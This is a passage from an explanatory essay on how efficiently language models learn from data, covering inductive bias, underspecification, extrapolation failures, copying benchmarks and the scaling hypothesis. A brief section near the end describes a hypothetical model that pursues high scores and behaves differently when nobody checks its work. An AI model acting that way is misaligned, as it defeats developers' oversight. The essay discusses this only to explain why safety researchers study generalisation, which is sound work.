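Patel's reply is stronger. People born blind or deaf lack most of one stream of input but are as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate through signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Since most of the bits in the calculation above come from the eyes, the raw volume of sensory data can't be what makes people learn quickly. Touch, movement and social contact could still help explain it, since blind and deaf children have them and GPT-3 did not.

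BabyLM has tested part of the objection directly. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the second round, which added text paired with images. No entry trained on images beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and neither did the only such entry in 2025. That year, entrants could also have their model interact with a larger one and learn from its feedback. The winner of that track, which learned from a teacher model's scores for its stories, averaged 54.4 on the language tasks. That was slightly above the baseline's 54.1 and well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached from plain text.

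*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports a worse result for a model trained on dialogue and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Its best version scored 56.4% on BLiMP, near chance, while the baseline scored 72.2%. It did better than the baseline at tracking which objects were in which box, scoring 36.0 against 28.1.

These experiments are a weak test of what Rowland describes. A model trained on captioned photographs can't pick up a toy, and scores from a teacher model are very different from a parent's attention. The experiments do show that adding pictures or conversation to current designs doesn't easily improve sample efficiency.

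### What evolution contributed

Another objection is that a newborn has already benefited from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas GPT-3 started from random numbers. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters carry two bits each, which comes to only about 0.75 gigabytes. GPT-3's parameters would take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. In his view, evolution produced good settings and goals for the brain's learning process, while the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

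A good inductive bias takes up very little space, though. A few lines of code can make a network apply the same filter everywhere in a picture, and that assumption greatly reduced the data needed in the image experiments. Evolution could have given children strong assumptions about people, objects or language without storing anything as large as GPT-3's weights.

If evolution gave children a head start, they do begin with better assumptions than a transformer, so this objection supports the fifth step. It counts only against using the comparison to measure how well each learns from a given starting point. Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human learning at MIT, likewise says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that today's AI starts "very dumb" and can become very smart, whereas "Humans are intelligent from the start."

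### Whether size or better training could close the gap

Patel's essay is part of a wider argument in 2026 about what the gap means. He thinks AI systems have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data, and that it is unclear whether sample efficiency has improved much. To teach a model a new professional skill, he says, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do it once or twice. Others argue that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that known methods could close much of the rest.

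One argument is that people may learn from few words because their brains are enormous. Larger models reach a given loss with less data, and the brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters.

Patel tests this with the Chinchilla formula, which has separate loss terms for model size and training data. When developers divide their compute between the two to minimize loss, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term under the original constants. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of data, the model could reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Epoch AI's corrected constants give about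 7. For GPT-3, which was already large for the amount of text it had, the corrected constants give less than 3.

Repeating the text also helps, but by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much fresh text. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of a little over 100, while the gap for GPT-3 is more than a thousand. The true combined gain is probably lower, because Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed text. However, both formulas come from much smaller models, with at most about 16 billion parameters for the Chinchilla formula and 8.7 billion for Muennighoff and colleagues', so applying them to an infinitely large model is a very long extrapolation.

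Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. His opponents point to other methods that companies have had little reason to use at scale while text was plentiful. One is to let a system learn a model of its environment and practise inside that model. In 2024, Wang and colleagues' EfficientZero V2 used this approach on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. Its average score was more than twice the human players', but it scored lower than they did on 11 games, many of which involved long searches with few rewards.

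Such methods usually save data by using more computation on each example, as ELC-BERT did with its 450 passes. Nobody has yet combined them in a system that learns language, so the claim that they would close the gap is still a prediction. The games EfficientZero V2 lost also suggest that extra practice doesn't fully replace knowing in advance what doors and ladders are for.

Both sides agree that the gap may not matter much in practice. Patel notes that a company can train a model once, at huge expense, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. For common office tasks, a large company can therefore afford the kind of training set that Geman and colleagues thought prohibitive. Patel expects more trouble in jobs that regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data.

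### Learning by a model that already knows a lot

People also bring a lot of earlier learning to any new task. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after some 16 years of experience with the physical world. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues changed the look of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys or enemies by sight. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish it, up from under 2.

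So the fairer comparison is between an experienced person and a model that has finished pretraining. Patel thinks the person still needs less data. He estimates that even if all 16 years of a teenager's life count as driving practice, self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data. The usual explanation is that a car's computer can hold only a small model, which needs more data to make up for its size. That may well be part of the reason, but nobody has yet shown that a large, broadly pretrained model can learn to drive in 20 hours.

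Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes a cleaner test. Models played the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, a list of the cards and the map, and were told to score as highly as possible in the last fifth of the games, take notes and learn from mistakes.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that a single experienced human player had reached. Epoch AI guesses that beginners would score between 0 and 8 in their first game, so the models didn't start badly. Model scores had risen over the previous year, but only because newer models began at a higher level.

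The models failed to learn some parts of the game. A player's cards also serve as health and remaining time, and enemies and obstacles use them up. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to this "fatigue", random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few strategies. Players build a new deck before each game, and their choice of deck can double the highest possible score, but in their practice games the models used one type of deck at least half the time, and some never changed it.

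Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, which raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. So the models could use some outside knowledge that they did not produce themselves.

The models' weights did not change between games, so this result is about learning within a prompt and a set of notes. When a person plays 30 games, their brain changes with each one. The failure may therefore be better evidence that the models lack a way to store experience than that they have poor inductive biases. Longer tests may also give different results. Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that run for at least 12 hours, with feedback along the way, so that they have longer to accumulate experience.

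By October, Epoch AI had updated the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. A clever human player might also spot such a card, but a perfect score doesn't show whether the model learned the card's value by playing or worked it out from the card list before its first game.

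## Where the training data leave the answer open

The claim's third premise, that enough data brings variance down, holds only for questions that the examples settle. When two rules fit every training example, as in the question-formation tests, more examples of the same kind don't help, and which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias. The choice doesn't matter for new cases that resemble the training data, because the two rules agree on them. On other cases, the learner's behaviour may depend on chance.

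### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same large collection of sentence pairs, called MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into an answer.

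The team tested the copies on held-out MNLI pairs and on HANS, a set of pairs that defeats common shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses only words from it. The three kinds of HANS pair below are cases where that gives the wrong answer:

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
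| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50% on the HANS pairs. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average, so the standard test did not show how much they differed elsewhere.

The standard test could miss this. If the shortcut and the grammatical rule disagreed on one MNLI pair in a thousand, a copy that relied entirely on the shortcut would lose about ten of the test's 9,815 pairs, or 0.1 points. That is much smaller than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst copies.

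A vote among all 100 copies would not have solved the problem either. It would get most of the swapped pairs wrong, because the average copy did. In the bias-variance decomposition, the spread between the copies is variance, but there is also bias, since the average answer is far from the truth. On the passive sentences in the last row there was hardly any variance, because nearly every copy made the same mistake.

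McCoy and colleagues think that many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, so small accidents decide which one a copy reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a 2022 study found that copies using grammar and copies using the shortcut sit in separate basins, meaning low-loss regions with higher loss between them. McCoy and colleagues suggested making the outcome more consistent through stronger inductive biases or training sets that cover more of the grammar.

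### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves the standard score. For example, one system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the right answer in the test images too, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. Linzen gives an example from language, in which people who write contradictions for sentence collections often just add "not", so a model learns to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that word. It then gives that answer for "The man is awake" and "The man is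 not sleeping", although the two sentences agree.

If the problem in cases like these is underspecification, some training runs pick up the bad habit and others don't, although one would expect all of them to. The models without the habit would then score just as well on the standard test, so adding a better inductive bias may not reduce ordinary accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues found signs of underspecification in systems for images, medical scans, health records and language. For language, they pretrained a larger version of BERT five times from different random starts, then fine-tuned each network 20 times. McCoy and colleagues, who had kept the pretrained network fixed, had guessed that repeating the pretraining would add more variation, and it did. On HANS, the five groups of fine-tuned models differed about five times as much as one would expect if the pretraining run made no difference.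 A model's rank on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS, with a correlation of 0.07.

In another test, the models had to identify which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their tendency to match "she" with jobs that more women hold varied about twofold, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on such a test describes one trained network and shouldn't be read as a fact about its design.

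### What broader data can settle

A few examples that distinguish between two rules can affect what a model learns more than many examples that fit both. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) reports an experiment that expanded MNLI with 101, 405 or 1,215 sentence pairs that had subject and object swapped. On pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", BERT was right 2% of the time with no added pairs and 47% of the time with 405.

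The effect was uneven, though. Accuracy on another construction rose only from 7% to 14%, and on one kind of sentence where the shortcut had given the right answer, it fell from 100% to 75%. BERT may have learned partly to use grammar and partly just to predict "doesn't follow" more often.

A bigger training set probably helps more if it comes from a broader source. Doubling MNLI adds more pairs that crowd workers wrote under the same instructions. A collection of web pages, novels and forum arguments also contains sentences written for other purposes, and some of them will happen to fit one candidate rule but not another. If one sentence in a million does so, a corpus of a billion sentences contains a thousand of them. This may be why the RoBERTa pretrained on 30 billion words generalized by grammatical features in tests where versions pretrained on less text relied on surface features.

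The number of training tokens is a rough measure of how many questions the data settle. It works reasonably well for web text, because a larger collection usually includes more kinds of text, but badly when the source contains none of the cases that would settle a question, such as sums longer than anyone writes out.

### The claim that networks only interpolate

In the 2022 forum post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, Delton, who works on AI for medical imaging, made the stronger claim that GPT-3 and other neural networks work mainly by interpolation, or filling in the space between training examples. Delton argued that they can't find a trend that continues beyond the data, so a network trained on points from the curve y = x² will never discover the formula, however many points or parameters it has.

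A common kind of neural network fits a curve with many short straight pieces. Suppose one is trained on points from the curve y = x² between x = −1 and x = 1. Beyond x = 1, its predictions eventually follow a straight line, with a slope of roughly 2 if it has fitted the curve well. At x = 10 it predicts about 19, but the correct value is 100. A million more training points between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there but leave the prediction at 10 about as wrong as before.

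The ninth-degree polynomial from the worked example does much better. Ten noise-free points are enough for it to recover x² exactly, so it predicts 100 at x = 10. But this works only because x² is one of the curves it can represent. If the true function were a wave that looks like x² near zero, the polynomial's prediction at 10 would be far off. The points between −1 and 1 are therefore not enough to determine which learner to trust.

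Delton offered GPT-3's physics scores as evidence. The model got 35% on multiple-choice questions at about high-school level, where guessing gives 25%, although the equations were probably in its training text. Delton also cited what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models with quite different inner workings fit the same data equally well, and inferred that training would rarely find the true rule. The Rashomon effect is much the same observation as underspecification, but Delton's conclusion is more pessimistic.

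Arjovsky reached a similar view before GPT-3 existed, in his doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019). He took the results of GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, as "evidence that scale is not enough". GPT-2 predicted text remarkably well but was poor at translating, summarising and answering questions. When asked "who" did something, it often named any character in the passage.

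That evidence was soon out of date, because within six months GPT-3 was answering most TriviaQA questions correctly with no examples in its prompt. The thesis also describes an experiment by Bahdanau and others that depends less on GPT-2. They trained networks to answer questions such as "Is X above Y?" about pictures of two symbols. The training data included only some combinations of symbols, with a million images for each. General-purpose networks failed on new combinations, but networks with a built-in tree structure, which processed each symbol and the relation in separate parts, got almost all of them right. Attempts to have networks learn that structure from the data mostly failed.

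### Grokking and other replies

Commenters on Delton's post objected that language models can't literally be interpolating, because nobody has enough text to surround every possible new sentence with similar ones. A network might interpolate in a learned internal space, where a new sentence lies close to familiar ones. But then "interpolation" no longer implies much of a limit. For example, if a network learned to represent numbers by their squares, y = x² would be a straight line in that representation.

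Another reply is based on grokking, which Delton treated as an important but rare exception. Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations with some entries left out. The networks first learned the training entries but did badly on the missing ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on the missing entries jumped to 100%. One commenter attributed this to the usual penalty on large weights, which favours a compact rule over a memorised table once both fit the training data. If so, grokking is a case of inductive bias determining which solution a network learns when more than one fits the data.

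Grokking shows that training can find an exact rule. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the held-out entries came from the same finite tables as the training examples. Training also doesn't always find the rule. Delton describes a study of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn one grid of cells into the next. The researchers built a convolutional network just large enough to compute the rules and trained it on over a million random grids. It couldn't learn to predict even two steps ahead, and the number of spare filter copies needed rose quickly with each further step.

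The reply that has held up best is that a model can learn a procedure and apply it one step at a time. Each step of a long problem may be familiar even if the whole problem is unlike anything in the training data. Recent tests support this, with some exceptions.

### Problems longer than those in training

In these tests, the model trains on short problems and then has to solve longer ones. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) compares networks that answer directly with networks that first write out their reasoning. The direct ones learned to judge relations up to five steps apart, but almost always answered "false" for true relations further apart. The networks that wrote out their reasoning still succeeded on longer problems.

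*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result for sequences of text operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. Models trained to write out each intermediate result on single operations and short sequences also did well on sequences of nine operations. They could also use an operation within a sequence when it had appeared in training only on its own. Models trained without the written steps were consistently inaccurate. Both groups could have learned the same rules, but the written steps gave one group far more examples of how to apply them.

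Written reasoning also has a limit, because the text grows longer than anything in training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tests a way around this, in which the model evaluates nested expressions by passing each inner part to a separate call that works on that part alone and returns the result. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the recursive version were both nearly perfect on problems within the training range. Beyond that range, the ordinary version got steadily worse with deeper nesting and sharply worse with longer reasoning. The recursive version stayed accurate until some individual calls became longer than any in training.

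Pretrained models can follow long chains of logic when each link is simple. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests 16 models with downloadable weights on logic chains of up to 128 steps. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, the five smaller instruction-tuned models still scored 100%, and the weakest model, a small reasoning model, scored 70% (margin of error 48% to 86%). If its errors are independent, that is about one error every 360 steps.

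In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) start from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly like a person who follows "quus", a rule that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. They conclude that good scores on a finite test can't show that a model has learned the intended rule, even if the test is out-of-distribution.

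Kripke was writing about people, so his argument doesn't identify a problem specific to models. Quus is also a longer rule than addition, so a learner that prefers short rules would never choose it. The experiments are more informative. Models received a rule for adding two numbers one digit at a time and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0% over the same range.

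If a model made errors at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 48% (0.9⁷), or from 82% to 25%, on sums with seven times as many digits. Qwen's decline is therefore not much worse than one would expect from a model that applies the rule with occasional errors, while Llama's is far worse. But even Qwen wasn't simply following the rule, since only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

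The models also had trouble when the numbers in school mathematics problems changed. They had to write a formula for one problem, then apply it to a second problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B completed both steps 87% of the time with ordinary numbers and 44% of the time with the most extreme ones. It wrote the formulas equally well in both cases, so the calculation caused the drop. All of these models worked without a calculator or code, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools might extend their range.

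### Copying a string

The seemingly trivial task of copying provides a clear recent example of inductive bias determining what the training data leave open. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of two symbols, up to about 4,000 tokens long, and lists of up to 500 numbers. All three often failed, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. They did worst on strings with many repeated parts.

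In copying tests like those of Zhou and colleagues, a model can either copy by position or find its most recent words in the original and write what comes next. The two methods give the same result on most ordinary text, where a run of words rarely occurs twice, but the second fails on repetitive strings like "0101010". Wen and colleagues found signs of both methods inside a small transformer that they trained to copy.

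They blame the usual position code, which encodes how far apart two tokens are. When a model copies a string of n symbols, the next symbol to copy is about n places back, so the distance changes with the string's length. Their alternative gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row at each line break. The symbol to copy is then always at the same offset in the row above.

The team pretrained models with each code on web text, then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows how often models with 730 million parameters copied a different, highly repetitive kind of string exactly:

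| Position code | Pretraining tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 15 billion | 15.5% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Usual | 100 billion | 24.7% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Rows and columns | 15 billion | 92.8% | 76.7% | 45.7% | 10.9% |
| Rows and columns | 100 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on nearly seven times as much text took the new design from 46% to 100% on strings of 4,000 tokens but hardly helped the usual design. The extra data helped little here without the right assumption. The two large models had almost the same loss on held-out web text, 2.381 for the usual design and 2.388 for the new one, so comparing their losses would not have shown that the new design was better at copying.

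These strings are deliberately unusual, and a model that can run code could copy them perfectly. The fix also depends on line breaks, although the team has a version that learns where rows begin.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models' programming skill carries over to languages they have rarely seen. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked models to solve them in five languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck programs, for instance, are written with only eight symbols and work by moving along a strip of memory cells. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays.

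The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five unusual languages, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems, even with the manual in the prompt and five rounds of feedback from running the code. Three solved examples in the prompt added 0.8 percentage points on average.

Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because these languages are hard for people too. The scores also don't track the amount of data. Befunge-98 has 86 projects on GitHub, far fewer than Brainfuck, yet its best score was higher (11.2% versus 6.2%).

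A follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave very different results. It let six models work as agents that could edit files and run programs, using four of the five languages. Average scores, reported in *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 86.9%. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote and debugged Python programs that generated the code, instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, scores fell by as much as 63 points.

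The agents turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, much as writing out steps does for long problems. This does go beyond the training data, but it relies heavily on what the data covered. It also requires some way to check the result, such as an interpreter, which is missing in many real situations.

### How the 2022 predictions fared

Delton predicted in the post that a completely different design would "soon" overtake transformers, and listed several candidates, but this has not happened. In 2026 Wen and colleagues were still tracing the copying failures of the leading models to the position codes of transformers.

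The post also called the economic value of very large models overhyped and predicted only modest products in the following year, such as better translation, text summaries and code completion. OpenAI released ChatGPT within that year.

Delton doubted that a larger GPT could work out general rules, like those for a pendulum, and apply them consistently. Models have since won gold medals in olympiad mathematics and solved research problems, which would be hard to do by only filling in gaps between examples. Delton also thought transformers' weakness at chaining steps together could be fixed, and suggested hand-written code to detect when chaining was needed. Instead, models learned to write out their own steps.

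The narrower argument has held up better. Networks that fit the training data equally well can behave very differently on other inputs, and the copying experiment shows that this was still true of models trained on 100 billion tokens.

### Why AI safety researchers care

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever earns a high score may give the same answers on every training example. If so, the training data don't determine which one results, and the model's inductive bias settles what it does in situations where the two would act differently, for instance when nobody is checking its work. Researchers can't tell from correct answers which kind of model they have. Barman and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem in 2026, when they gave models a geometric rule and asked them to apply it and show their working. Only two of the models, Qwen3-8B and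 Qwen3-32B, gave sound derivations for nearly all of their correct answers.

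## Whether the approach kept working after GPT-3

According to the fifth premise, GPT-3 gained a general ability from its text and could apply it to new tasks. Many people concluded that researchers should keep training larger transformers on more text, and that the remaining weaknesses would then go away. Developers have done so since 2020, but they have also done other things, which makes the results harder to interpret.

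### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gave the advice its best-known form. (Gwern is the pen name of an independent essayist.) The "strong" version of the hypothesis starts from a network design that scales well, such as attention or convolution. Researchers can then train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" because that is the easiest way to do well on so much varied material. This combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

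- **The loss keeps falling** as developers add parameters, text and computing power.
- **Abilities follow.** A lower loss brings new skills, and brings them fast enough to matter.
- **No new structure is needed.** Researchers don't have to invent special parts for reasoning, memory or planning.

Gwern contrasted this with a "weak" version, attributed to DeepMind, in which each part of an intelligent system can scale but researchers still have to invent the parts one at a time.

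Gwern's explanation of why scaling works relies on an inductive bias. In this explanation, a large network behaves like an average of many smaller models, and the averaging favours simple ones. Memorising a few sums takes less room than encoding the rule of addition, so a network that sees little arithmetic will memorise. The internet contains too many sums to memorise, so for a network trained on all of it, encoding the rule takes less room. On this account, the preference for simplicity remains, and the training text rules out the simple answers that are wrong. GPT-3 had not fully learned the rule, since it still got a fifth of its three-digit additions wrong.

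Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, were more cautious. They expected that scaling up pure prediction would run into limits and that developers would have to add something else. One reason was that the training objective gives every token the same weight, however important it is. They also thought that useful systems, such as assistants, are better seen as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions, and that a model trained only on text lacks experience of the physical world. They suggested learning the objective from people, adding images, and using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success). Developers have since done all three.

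### How far the loss fell

Loss fell by about a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from 2.3 to 1.73 when both are measured with natural logarithms. Gwern calculated that it had roughly halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms.

The formula makes the loss proportional to 1/C^0.048, where C is computing power. A thousand times more computing power therefore cuts the loss by 28%, and Gwern projected a loss of 1.24 for a model trained with that much. In this formula the loss can fall towards zero, whereas the Chinchilla-style formulas have a floor of about 1.7 to 1.8. The formulas were fitted to different text, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the curve probably has to flatten sooner than the 2020 formula implies.

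Developers kept scaling up both computing power and training data. According to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 was trained with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that the training sets of leading language models grow by a factor of 2.7 each year.

Expectations for further scaling have fallen. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that 2020 to 2025 had been the "age of scaling". He thought that another 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that the field was returning to an age of research. He also mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that scaling would keep bringing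 improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Forethought judges, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), that shortages of good text are already somewhat reducing the gains from pretraining. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) describes a Stanford study from November, which reported that scaling is hitting limits.

The first claim has held up well past GPT-3, but how far is uncertain. The evidence here is mostly the judgment of informed people and includes no published loss curve for a leading model.

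### When the text runs out

At a conference in December 2024, Sutskever warned of "peak data". He compared training data to fossil fuels and said that "we have but one internet", while computing power keeps growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*.

Villalobos and colleagues, who work with Epoch AI, had estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. The estimate adjusts for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. Their 90% range ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and they gave an 80% chance that developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032.

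Their previous forecast, from 2022, was 2024. They had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality because they assumed that half of good training text had to come from sources like books and scientific papers. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages can do better than curated text, which raised the estimate by a factor of five. Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that models can be trained on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five.

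The date also depends on whether developers want to save on training compute or on the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of text to last until 2028 at the ratio that makes the best use of training compute, until 2027 if companies overshoot that ratio moderately, and only until 2025 if they overshoot it a hundredfold.

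*AI in 2030* kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens in September 2025 and said that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. As a rough check, a training set that started at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in 2020 and grew 2.7-fold a year would reach 300 trillion in 2027.

Some languages are already short of training text. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese makes up the same share of the whole stock of text, it amounts to about 4 trillion tokens.

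Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues think this would bring gains worth up to another 100-fold increase in computing power before levelling off. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio might increase the stock of training data tenfold or more, though nobody knows how useful a token of video is for learning to reason.

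### Whether abilities followed

Gwern supports the second claim by describing what a model still has to learn at each stage of training. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and people need about 0.7 bits.

Late in training, learning an important skill barely lowers the loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but Gwern estimates that mastering such pronouns lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Common sense and logic affect predictions even more rarely. A small drop in loss could therefore bring a large gain in ability. But learning those skills might also take an impossible amount of text, which Gwern listed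 among the reasons for doubt, along with the possibility that abstraction requires a different architecture.

nost, the blogger who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, made this the point of disagreement in 2021. nost accepted that the loss would keep falling, and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities. But if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes vastly more data and computing power than anyone can afford, both points are irrelevant. nost noted that on most tasks GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT 500 times smaller, and expected larger models to make existing skills more reliable without adding new ones. They would be "highly impactful, but banal", and weak at abstract reasoning.

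The forecast about reasoning was wrong about AI systems. It is harder to judge whether it was right about language models that developers only make larger, because nobody completed that experiment.

Language models have kept improving on broad measures of ability. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above that trend.

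People who train models are less impressed by benchmarks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, described a recurring cycle in which a new model comes out, people say it must be general intelligence, and after about a month of use it starts to feel dumb. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, saw some risk that models would excel at everything people put into a benchmark while still falling short at real work, though he thought this unlikely.

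### Whether the design had to change

Gwern thought that even recurrent networks would probably have worked and that transformers mostly offered efficiency. In its newsletter, Epoch AI extended Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers to 10^23 operations, a third of what GPT-3 took. At that scale, an LSTM using the older way of dividing up a computing budget would need more than 20,000 times as much computation to do equally well. Matching GPT-3 with an LSTM would have taken over 6 × 10^27 operations. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude and could be far off, but a gap anywhere near that size would determine whether a project happens at all.

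Most of the 20,000 came from two changes, the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Other refinements added very little. The third claim has therefore held up well on architecture. Researchers have kept the transformer, with modifications.

Better designs also can't easily explain the speed of progress. A guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks aren't that different. Better data is one plausible explanation, and Patel and Han's measurements also point to it. Developers moved from messy web pages to filtered text and then to text that other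 models wrote. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from BERT's outputs and kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of the training compute.

### Reinforcement learning and generated data

The largest change was in training. In the current form of reinforcement learning, a pretrained model tries to solve a problem, writing out its reasoning in perhaps thousands of tokens. A program or another model grades the answer, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. This repeats over a large set of problems.

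Reasoning training uses very little human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model started this training from tens of millions of tokens of problems with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens while working on them. The model has to generate so much text because it learns little from each attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the average is about 0.01 bits per attempt.

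Pretraining makes this feasible because the bias a model learns from text narrows its search to plausible answers. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get a few successes to learn from after a few thousand attempts. A network with random weights, guessing a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000, would succeed about once in 10^47 tries.

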